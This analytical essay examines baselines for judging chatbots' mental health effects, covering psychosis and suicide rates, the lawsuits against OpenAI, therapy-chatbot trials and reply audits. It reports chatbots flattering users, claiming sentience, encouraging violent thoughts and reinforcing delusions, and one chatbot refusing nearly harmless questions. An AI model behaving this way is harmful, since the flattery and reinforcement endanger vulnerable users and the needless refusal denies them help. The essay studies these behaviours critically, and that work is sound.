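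If all 1.2 million users flagged in one week had the risk that Litman described, 36,000 to 48,000 of them would die by suicide within about two years, whether or not ChatGPT contributed. That estimate is probably too high, because a flagged conversation is much weaker evidence than a clinical assessment. Even so, a large number of deaths among people who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT would not by itself show that ChatGPT had raised their risk, and could occur even if ChatGPT had lowered it.

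### What a single case can show

A chatbot could harm some users even if the total number of cases looks normal. If it tripled the risk of psychosis for 1% of users and left everyone else's unchanged, total cases would rise by 2%. Among 1.2 billion users, that is about 6,400 extra cases a year, far too few to notice against the background rate. A chatbot could also cause some cases and prevent an equal number, leaving the total unchanged.

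A count of new disorders would also miss people who were already ill and got worse, the pattern that the Vanderbilt and Danish records describe most often. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with a drug-induced manic episode. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He would add one case to a count of new disorders with or without the chatbot, even if it made his episode longer or more dangerous.

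Transcripts can provide evidence of this kind of contribution. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. About one in three times that a user admitted to thinking about violence, the chatbot responded with encouragement. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

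Moore and colleagues chose these people because they had been harmed, and had no transcripts from similar users who stayed well. If chatbots flatter everyone that often, the 80% figure does not explain why these 19 came to harm. But a message that encourages someone to act on a violent thought still shows what the chatbot contributed to that conversation, however many other users are fine. It does not show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

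### What the lawsuits allege

The lawsuits over chatbot users' suicides rely on case-specific evidence. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence after his suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said the same day that its top priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn’t make a hard moment worse", and described safeguards it hoped to improve.

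In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion involve deaths, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48. The litigation was still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

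The relevant background rate depends on the plaintiff's medical history. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide and, according to the complaint, had no history of mental health problems. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another case, in which a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His background risk was much higher than the teenager's, so OpenAI could more easily argue that the crisis would have happened anyway. But part of his claim is that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse, which can't be assessed using a background rate for new illness.

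Population figures alone would not help the plaintiffs much, because the estimated rate ratios are well below 2, the doubling of risk that many courts look for. A ratio of 1.38 would mean that AI accounts for about 27% of new psychotic disorders among users, and a ratio of 1.04 would mean about 4%.

But those ratios are averages over all users, most of whom may never confide in a chatbot. If all the extra cases at the higher estimate occurred among the 10% of users who use chatbots most, and that group otherwise had average risk, its rate ratio would be about 4.8. The plaintiffs would want that group as the reference class, while OpenAI would prefer all users.

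### Data that would settle the rate

OpenAI and other chatbot companies hold much of the missing information. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, one respondent asks companies to share de-identified conversations so that independent researchers can assess how common the harms are. Clinicians could then check how many flagged users have symptoms. Companies could also report how many different people their systems flag in a year, and how many had shown no signs before.

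Researchers cannot tell from conversations alone which users receive a diagnosis or die. To find out, they would need the usage logs and linked health records that an emulated trial would use, plus death records, with users' consent or under strict privacy rules. They could then compare users with similar non-users, and heavy users with light ones, while allowing for confounding by indication.

The smaller the effect, the larger such a study would have to be. With equal numbers of users and non-users, researchers would need about a million person-years in total for an 80% chance of detecting a rate ratio of 1.38 at the usual 5% significance level. Denmark, with about six million people, could provide that within a year. Detecting a ratio of 1.04 would take about 85 million person-years, and even a slight difference between users and non-users could produce a ratio that small. Separate analyses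 of heavy users, young adults and people with an earlier diagnosis would therefore be more informative, as they were for myocarditis. For people who are already ill, researchers would measure relapses and hospital stays, since these people cannot become new cases.

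## Control groups in trials of therapy chatbots

Randomized trials avoid confounding by indication, but researchers still choose the baseline when they decide what the control group receives. Some trials have compared therapy chatbots with a waiting list, and others with a workbook, ChatGPT or human counsellors. The results range from clear benefits to none.

### What each control group cancels out

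*Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) lists many reasons symptoms can change during a trial: the specific effect of the treatment, general effects of being treated (such as attention and hope), natural recovery, regression to the mean (people who join at an unusually bad time tend to improve anyway), and other factors unrelated to treatment.

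Comparison with any randomized control group removes the effects of natural recovery, regression to the mean and outside events, because these affect both groups about equally. The types of control group differ in which other effects they remove.

| Control group | What participants get | What the difference between groups still includes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Questionnaires, and a promise of the treatment later | The treatment, attention, hope, and any effect of being told to wait |
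| Usual care | Whatever care they would ordinarily receive | The treatment's advantage over ordinary care, including any extra attention and hope |
| Placebo | A convincing imitation without the supposed active ingredient | The active ingredient |
| Active control | Another real treatment | How much better or worse the treatment is than the alternative |

Placebos work in drug trials because patients can't tell a dummy pill from a real one, but people usually know whether they are getting therapy. If researchers gave the control group a sham chatbot that only made polite conversation, participants who saw through it would stop expecting to improve, and the comparison would no longer control for the effect of expectation.

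### How much waiting lists inflate results

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 333 trials of human-supported therapy for adult depression, with 41,480 participants. It measured the effect using Hedges' g, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The effect was 0.95 in trials that compared therapy with a waiting list and 0.63 in trials that compared it with usual care, so therapy looked about 50% more effective against a waiting list.

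The difference could arise because people on waiting lists improve less, or because therapy works better in trials that use waiting lists. Cuijpers and colleagues checked both explanations by measuring how much each group improved from start to finish.

| Type of trial | Improvement with therapy | Improvement in the control group | Effect of therapy compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 1.52 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
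| Usual care | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The therapy groups improved by similar amounts, while people on waiting lists improved much less than people in usual care. Trials with waiting lists also differed in other ways, such as more often testing guided self-help and recruiting people from the community, but the gap remained after Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for these differences.

Symptoms fell by at least half in 16% of patients on waiting lists and 19% of those in usual care, compared with 42% and 36% in the corresponding therapy groups. These figures are less clear evidence that the control groups are responsible, because the therapy groups differed by 6 percentage points and the control groups by only 3. The difference between the therapy groups could be due to chance, however.

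Cuijpers and colleagues suggest that people on a waiting list put off trying to change until their treatment starts. The data would also fit a simpler explanation. Usual care can include real treatment, so people who get it may improve more than people who get nothing. In that case, the waiting list and usual care are different baselines, and the waiting list is not biased.

To find out whether being on a waiting list keeps people from improving, researchers would have to compare people on one with people who get no treatment and expect none. Tong and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that made this comparison for face-to-face therapy and found that people on waiting lists did worse. The analysis describes the waiting list as a possible "nocebo", a harmful counterpart of a placebo. Tong and colleagues disagree, because in trials of digital therapies, depression fell by 0.29 standard deviations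 among people who had been on a waiting list for 9 to 24 weeks. This doesn't settle the question, since those people might have improved more if nobody had told them to wait.

### Chatbots compared with waiting

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on a trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who got Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list, both after four weeks of daily prompts to use it and four weeks later.

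Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes the researcher Jacobson as calling the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial can't show this, because nobody in it was assigned to cognitive therapy. Tappin makes a similar criticism, but adds that for some people the alternative to a chatbot is months of waiting. For them, a waiting list is the right baseline. Heinz and colleagues themselves recommend testing Therabot against an active control and in-person therapy.

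*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of patients in London who were on a real waiting list for talking therapy from the National Health Service. Some of them got a chatbot called Wysa while they waited. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. However, only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

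Over three weeks, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared 44 people who used a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, 60 who used ChatGPT, and 43 who only filled in questionnaires. Kuta calls the last group an assessment-only control, but it was in effect a waiting list, because its members had been promised access to ChatMind afterwards.

On a depression scale from 0 to 27, scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than in the control group, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. Kuta notes that both figures are below the 3.3 points usually considered a meaningful change. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. More than a third of each group did not complete the final survey.

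### Chatbots compared with other help

Kuta's trial also estimates what a specialized therapy chatbot adds to a general one, since it asked both groups to have nine conversations with an AI, one group with ChatMind and the other with ChatGPT. ChatMind's advantage in depression was only 0.19 points. The 95% interval ran from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's favor, so a substantial difference in either direction is still possible.

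The makers of Limbic Care, a therapy app with a chatbot, compared it with a PDF workbook containing the same exercises. This isolates the effect of delivering the exercises through an app and chatbot. Over six weeks, app users spent an average of 61 minutes on the exercises and workbook users spent 16, but their symptoms fell by similar amounts. Anxiety scores fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbook, and depression scores fell by 3.0 and 2.8 points respectively.

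App users who completed more of the personalized "guided sessions" had larger reductions in anxiety. But users chose how many to complete, so this comparison was not randomized, and more motivated people might have improved more anyway. The trial also had no untreated group, so both treatments may have helped, or neither. In the 107 trials that Tong and colleagues reviewed, depression in control groups of all kinds fell by an average of 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks.

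Older chatbots also appear more effective when the control group is a waiting list. According to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, the chatbot Woebot reduced depression by 0.44 standard deviations compared with a self-help e-book, while a pilot trial found a difference of 0.98 between a chatbot and a waiting list. The trials differed in other ways too, so the control groups may not explain the whole gap. Earlier reviews often combined trials with different control groups, according to *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and an average over such trials doesn't correspond to any one baseline.

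Comparisons with human therapists are also difficult because people may respond differently when they know they are talking to a machine. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) describes a trial that used deception to address this. Thirty young adults in China had text conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Thirty others had text conversations with trained psychology and psychiatry undergraduates but were told that their counsellor was an AI. Both groups had eight one-hour sessions over four weeks, and a third group of 30 got no intervention.

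On a scale from 0 to 21, anxiety fell by 1.94 points with the chatbot and 3.57 with the students. In the main analysis, neither group did significantly better than the group with no intervention. The students' group did significantly better when the researchers excluded three people who had dropped out, but a result that depends on three people is weak evidence either way.

Presenting the students as an AI made the two groups' expectations more alike. But the students had practiced writing like an AI, and some participants found their replies mechanical. The human baseline was therefore supervised students imitating a chatbot, which may underestimate what a professional could achieve while openly working as a human.

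### When the human therapy does no better than waiting

The largest of these trials, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, randomized 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, in-person group therapy or a waiting list. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy on the same scale from 0 to 21, so a headline saying that AI had beaten human therapists would be accurate.

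But Kai also beat the waiting list by 2.15 points, almost exactly the same margin. For anxiety, group therapy did no better than waiting. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, give average scores for what appears to be the same trial, with 977 students:

| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
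|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| Anxiety after | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| Depression before | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| Depression after | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |

More than half of Kai's advantage in anxiety comes from the other groups getting worse. The advantage may still be real, because Kai's users might also have become more anxious without it. But control groups in such trials normally improve, so this worsening is unusual. One possible reason is Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, which took place during the trial's April to October run. Kai was available at any hour, while the therapy groups met once a week, so the result may partly reflect the value of constant access during a crisis.

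Drug regulators use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups, discusses it mainly for trials in which a new treatment performs about as well as an established one. That result could mean that both worked or that neither did. Adding a group that gets a placebo or no treatment helps show which.

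Kai outperformed group therapy on anxiety, so the trial was able to detect a difference. But the therapy, as delivered, had no detectable effect on anxiety compared with the waiting list. Kai's advantage over therapy is therefore little more informative than its advantage over the waiting list. Without the waiting list, readers would probably have assumed that the therapy worked and that Kai worked better.

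Kai's clearest advantage over human therapy was on an outcome that the therapy did not improve, so the results for depression are more informative about how Kai compares with effective therapy. Group therapy had some effect on depression, beating the waiting list by 1.25 points. Kai beat group therapy by only 0.65 points, which did not meet the trial's threshold for significance.

The group therapy was also a weak example of human care. Each group had about 20 students, so an equal share of a 90-minute session would have given each student four and a half minutes to speak. Students spent similar amounts of time in both treatments, about 82 minutes a week with Kai and 77 in group therapy, allowing for missed sessions. But Kai adapted to each student, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of individual attention. A comparison with individual therapy would address this.

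Kai was not purely an AI service either, because licensed clinicians reviewed conversations its software flagged as risky. HCPLive identifies Shoshani as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes Kai. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that students rated their own symptoms and that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up.

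### Loneliness experiments

Researchers have used a wider range of baselines for loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did, while YouTube and sitting alone did not reduce it. The researchers chose YouTube because social media and videos were the most common technological remedies for loneliness that people named in a small preliminary survey. Nobody surveyed mentioned an AI companion. YouTube is therefore a realistic baseline for people who would otherwise be looking at a screen.

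Sitting alone with nothing to do is a less realistic control condition, since few lonely people would choose to spend 15 minutes that way. If participants find it unpleasant, a chatbot could look better than it would compared with an ordinary evening alone.

The experiment also included a chatbot that the researchers presented as a human. Comparing it with the chatbot that was identified as one shows the effect of believing that one's partner is a person. The trial with student counsellors presented the students as chatbots, but it can't measure the effect of that belief because it had no group that knew its counsellors were human.

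Tappin describes two further experiments. In one, people assigned to talk to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who weren't. This comes closer to comparing the chatbot with what people would otherwise do. In the other, GPT-4 reduced loneliness compared with writing in a journal, so its benefit probably doesn't come only from putting feelings into words. But even a week is too short to show whether people who use a chatbot every day gradually see less of their friends and family.

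### Harms in the trials

Trials can also show whether a chatbot makes people worse, but only if researchers count harms carefully. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) reports that 4 of the 336 students who used the chatbot Kai and 5 of the 331 in group therapy had minor, temporary increases in distress. Nobody had a serious adverse event. The rates are 1.2% and 1.5%, which gives a rate ratio of 0.79. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9, so the true rate with Kai could be anywhere from a fifth of the rate in group therapy to almost three times that rate.

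These counts can't include everyone who got worse. Average anxiety in the therapy group rose by 1.18 points, which adds up to about 382 points across 324 students. No student's score could rise by more than 21 points, so at least 19 students must have become more anxious, and probably far more did.

We can roughly estimate how many students became more anxious. The trial's published statistics imply that individual changes in anxiety had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 14% of students in group therapy and on the waiting list got worse by at least four points, compared with about 3% of Kai's users. Four points is around the smallest change researchers usually consider meaningful.

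Meta-analyses of therapy for adult depression have found that roughly 5% of patients get reliably worse during treatment, compared with roughly 10% in control groups. By that standard, the therapy group in Israel did unusually badly, and Kai's users did about as well as patients in ordinary therapy. The comparison is approximate because the studies covered different conditions and defined getting worse differently. Still, a chatbot whose users worsen 5% of the time is not necessarily more harmful than a human therapist, and may be less harmful than no treatment.

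Reported harm rates depend partly on how researchers count harms, so two groups' rates are comparable only when researchers ask both groups the same questions. In the Limbic trial, researchers asked participants every week about any new problem with their physical or mental health, whether or not it was related to the treatment. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one. Comparing that 37% with the 1.2% for Kai would make Limbic look about 30 times as harmful, but the gap may only reflect the different questions.

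Serious harms are harder to assess because they are rare. If each user has a probability p of serious harm, the chance of seeing none among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Kai, 3 ÷ 336 is about 0.9%, so seeing no serious events in 12 weeks is compatible with a true rate of almost one in a hundred. Among a million users, that would be about 9,000 people. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 users with no serious event.

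New psychotic disorders are even rarer. At the background rate of 26.6 per 100,000 person-years, 336 people followed for 12 weeks would be expected to have 0.02 cases. Even if Kai had multiplied the risk by ten, there would have been about an 80% chance of no cases.

The trials also excluded many of the people most at risk. Shoshani and colleagues did not admit students who were psychotic, acutely suicidal, or already receiving therapy or psychiatric medication. Kuta excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and the trial with student counsellors excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness.

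Staff in the Therabot trial also intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. In the trial with student counsellors, researchers monitored every chatbot conversation. The trials therefore measured the harms of supervised chatbots. Rates of harm could be higher among people who confide in a chatbot at home, where no clinician reads the conversation.

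## Judging chatbot replies against experts, ordinary people and earlier software

Trials of therapy chatbots are too small to catch rare harms, and several excluded the people most at risk. To learn how chatbots respond to someone who is suicidal or delusional, researchers send scripted messages and score the replies. These audits put nobody at risk and can cover thousands of conversations, but they measure only what a chatbot writes, not how it affects the reader. They also need a baseline, since a reply that omits three of ten recommended steps might be worse than a counsellor's but better than a friend's.

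### Scores against an ideal standard

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. They also heavily revised AI-drafted lists of what a good reply to each conversation should do, such as naming a particular crisis service. Each item on the final lists has a weight from 1 to 20. A panel of three language models judged the replies, and a model's score is the share of the total weight it earned. The best model scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4% and the worst 41.2%.

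The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%, but this isn't a human baseline. The clinicians could see the list of criteria, and most were editing an AI's draft, whereas the chatbots saw only the conversation. Rein and colleagues also say that the figure shows the criteria can be met and is not a human baseline. Nobody knows what a crisis counsellor would score with only the user's messages to go on.

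In TIME, Nix (2026), *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, summarizes new research as showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Rein and colleagues found a similar pattern. When a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended action involving resources 35.3% of the time. In a random sample of 200 conversations with such a miss, 5.5% offered no route to human help. The failure rate among recognized crises is therefore about 35% if a reply must include every resource-related action the clinicians recommended, and about 2% (5.5% of 35.3%) if any route to a person is enough.

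The scores also depend on what the criteria reward. Every conversation has a criterion about disclaimers because the AI that drafted the lists worked from a fixed set of topics. The median model met only 8.3% of these criteria, but the clinicians often disagreed about which replies met them. Longer replies also tend to score higher, and a simple adjustment for length moves the top model to seventh place. When Rein and colleagues showed a model a reply that met a criterion its own reply had failed, the model usually preferred its own. For missed actions involving resources, 39% of the models' explanations defended the omission. A model's defense of its own reply is weak evidence, but the score can't establish whether a particular omission matters clinically.

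*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) also automates the user. One language model plays 100 invented people, most of them at some risk of suicide, and another judges how safely the chatbot responds. Clinicians helped write the judging rules, and the AI judge agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. This supports the AI judge's scores, but the test scores only chatbots, so it has no human score to compare them with either.

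In a study of medical advice described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), 16 physicians marked the answers that four chatbots each gave to the same 222 questions, which were written to sound like patients' own. They rated 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe (about 30 of the 222) and 5% of Claude's (about 11). Because the physicians only marked answers, deciding whether 13.5% is high for medical advice would require comparing it with the rate for doctors who answered the same questions and were marked in the same way.

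Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to resources such as helplines in about 25% of conversations. Brewster, one of the study's researchers, cautions that without comparing the chatbots with clinicians, "it is hard to make a general statement about quality."

A developer doesn't need a human score to act on these results. If a chatbot leaves out a crisis line that it could easily have included, the developer can fix that no matter how often counsellors leave it out too. The human score matters when someone claims that chatbots are unusually bad at this, or that people in crisis would be better off talking to somebody else.

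### Harmless prompts as the control

Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, used ChatGPT's own replies to neutral messages as the control. They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send and paired each with a neutral message of similar length and structure. In August 2025 they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Two clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it. When the two ratings differed by one step, Shen and colleagues used the milder one.

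In separate analyses of each version, the free version's odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for neutral ones (95% interval 18 to 113). The ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5. The main analysis, which combined the versions, gave about 26 for the free version and 8.5 for GPT-5, so news reports of the study give different numbers.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 43 therefore doesn't mean that poor replies were 43 times as common, or show how common they were. The example below illustrates why, using invented respondents and ratings simplified to good and poor.

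| Respondent | Poor replies to neutral messages | Poor replies to psychotic messages | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 5% | 69% | 42 |
| Chatbot B | 1% | 30% | 42 |
| Careful clinician | 0.1% | 4% | 42 |
| Chatbot C | 50% | 90% | 9 |

The careful clinician has the same ratio as chatbot A, which replies badly to most psychotic messages. Chatbot C has the lowest ratio but gives the worst replies to both kinds of message. The ratio rises when poor replies to neutral messages are very rare, and that seems to have happened here. According to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, clinicians rated most replies to the neutral messages completely appropriate.

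The same clinicians rated replies to both the psychotic and the neutral messages, so strict marking or generally poor writing can't explain the gap. However, psychotic messages are also harder to answer well. A good reply has to recognize the problem, avoid reinforcing it, convey urgency and offer help, none of which a neutral message requires. Any respondent, including a therapist, would probably show some gap.

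The headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, doesn't mention the neutral messages used as the baseline, so readers could think the comparison is with the paid version or with a person. In the same article, Jutla, one of the researchers, says that in media reports ChatGPT seemed to affirm psychotic ideas "rather than pushing back against it as a human might". The study has no data on how people would respond, though his guess is reasonable. The researchers also judged the rate of poor replies unacceptable for clinical use, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026). That judgment compares the replies with an ideal standard and would depend on the percentage of poor replies, whatever the odds ratio.

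### Therapists answering the same messages

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) had 17 licensed therapists type replies to two scripted clients, one with a relationship problem and one with depression who became suicidal. Chatbots had received the same messages in May 2024. The researchers counted how often each group used various techniques.

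| Average per respondent | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Affirming remarks | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring remarks | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists asked about twice as many questions as the chatbots, and the chatbots gave more than twice as many suggestions. This is useful evidence about style, but Scholich and colleagues also conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for mental health conversations, particularly in a crisis. They base this partly on the therapists' opinions of the chatbots' conversations. The therapists ranked three chatbots without knowing which was which, but they didn't rank other therapists' replies alongside them, so the study can't show how often a therapist would have handled the suicidal client badly.

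The script may also have put the therapists at a disadvantage. The client's next message was the same whatever the therapists wrote, so their questions never produced new information. In a real session, an early question might have changed the rest of the conversation.

A checklist like the one in *DistressBench* could make the therapists look worse than the chatbots, because the therapists wrote about a quarter as many words and so had fewer chances to meet each criterion. A low score might reflect a real omission, such as failing to mention a crisis line, or a sensible decision to ask one question at a time.

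### What makes a human baseline sound

Studies that compare AI with people should describe the human test in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also report what resources people could use and how the human test differed from the AI test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment or an earlier model's score. These requirements apply equally well to tests of chatbots that answer people in distress.

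The number of people in a baseline limits what it can show. In *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage*, two nurse practitioners and ChatGPT rated the same written cases. Two people are too few to separate the habits of a profession from their own. A study of 17 therapists would be better, but still small for studying failures. If all 17 handled a crisis well, the true failure rate among similar therapists could still be as high as 16%.

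The baseline also depends on who takes part. Scholich and colleagues recruited partly by emailing 200 therapists, and those who volunteer for a study of chatbots may be unusually skilled or unusually suspicious of AI. A person who contacts a crisis line gets whoever is on shift, so the baseline for that service should include average and tired staff as well as the best.

The chatbot and the baseline should also be given the same instructions and task. A human who has seen the scoring criteria is taking an easier test than a chatbot that hasn't. A therapist who normally works by talking may do worse in text, so a comparison done in text is more relevant to text-based services than to ordinary therapy.

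Time and incentives are harder to match, because a chatbot doesn't get tired or need paying. The therapists spent about 20 minutes on both scripts and received $75 after the interview. Nobody's life depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than they would with a client, but they also didn't have to answer while a distressed person waited. It is probably best to copy the conditions of the service the chatbot might replace.

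The same markers should score both groups' replies without knowing who wrote each one. This is difficult when one group writes more than three times as much. Researchers could set a word limit for everyone, but the chatbot's replies would then differ from those its users see.

Crisis line counsellors could provide a strong baseline for *DistressBench* by typing replies to the same 718 conversations at their normal pace, without seeing the criteria. The median chatbot's 71.4% would look good if the counsellors averaged 60%, but poor if they averaged 90%. In the latter case, the researchers could also see which steps the counsellors took that the chatbots missed.

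### Strangers, columnists and friends

Many people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel would otherwise have asked someone they know. A study in *Science* found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly anonymous Reddit users and advice columnists. Tappin objects that spouses and friends may flatter people more than strangers do, and possibly more than chatbots do.

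Suppose strangers approve of 40% of the actions people describe, and chatbots approve 49% more often, or about 60% of the time. If friends approve of 70%, chatbots approve about 15% less often than friends do. The 70% is invented, and we can't know whether chatbots really approve more or less often than friends without recording what friends say about the same quarrels.

The study also included experiments in which people discussed a real conflict with either a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. But in one experiment, the researchers instructed the unflattering chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference there could come from flattery making people stubborn, from condemnation making them apologetic, or from both. The condemning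 chatbot is also an unrealistic baseline, because few people would otherwise take their quarrels to someone determined to condemn them.

Tappin's objection is convincing about chatbots' effect on society, which depends on what they replace. But the comparison with strangers still has some value. Strangers have no friendship to protect, so their verdicts roughly indicate how an impartial person would see the quarrel. A chatbot that approves of users' conduct far more often than strangers do is probably giving some people bad advice, even if their friends would have said the same. A friend may also know the other person involved and can correct a one-sided story, while a chatbot usually has only the user's account.

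Researchers can use more than one human baseline at once. *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts* compared four chatbots' predictions about people with schizophrenia with those of professionals and the general public. ChatGPT-3.5 was more pessimistic about recovery with treatment than either group, so its pessimism doesn't depend on which group is the baseline. The other three chatbots were close to the professionals.

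### Earlier versions of the same chatbot

Developers often compare a new model with an old one, and the result can depend on which old one they choose. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models and Ash, a mental health chatbot, 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question was. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that chatbots in an earlier test with the same questions did well on the lowest-risk and highest-risk ones but were inconsistent on those in between. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

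| Risk of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On high-risk questions, GPT-5.2 was more cautious than GPT-5.1 but less cautious than GPT-5. OpenAI could truthfully report an improvement or a decline, depending on which earlier model it used as the baseline. That group has only five questions, so a few changes in how the models handle particular wordings could explain both shifts.

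Ash avoided direct answers at every risk level, even to questions that clinicians considered almost harmless. Across all 30 questions, it answered directly 11% of the time on average, compared with 54% for GPT-5. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, list the 11% among Ash's rates of "enabling or harmful content", but both averages include direct answers to the almost harmless questions. On the riskiest questions, Ash, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were about equally cautious.

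In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. In 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All 17 recommended help, almost always in the first reply, but they varied widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped sooner, and in OpenAI's two pairs persistence fell by about half.

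Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so it is unclear whether this is a decline. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe after the conversation moved on. The Claude models rarely repeated the advice but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. An evaluator needs an ideal standard or evidence about users to say whether the newer versions are better.

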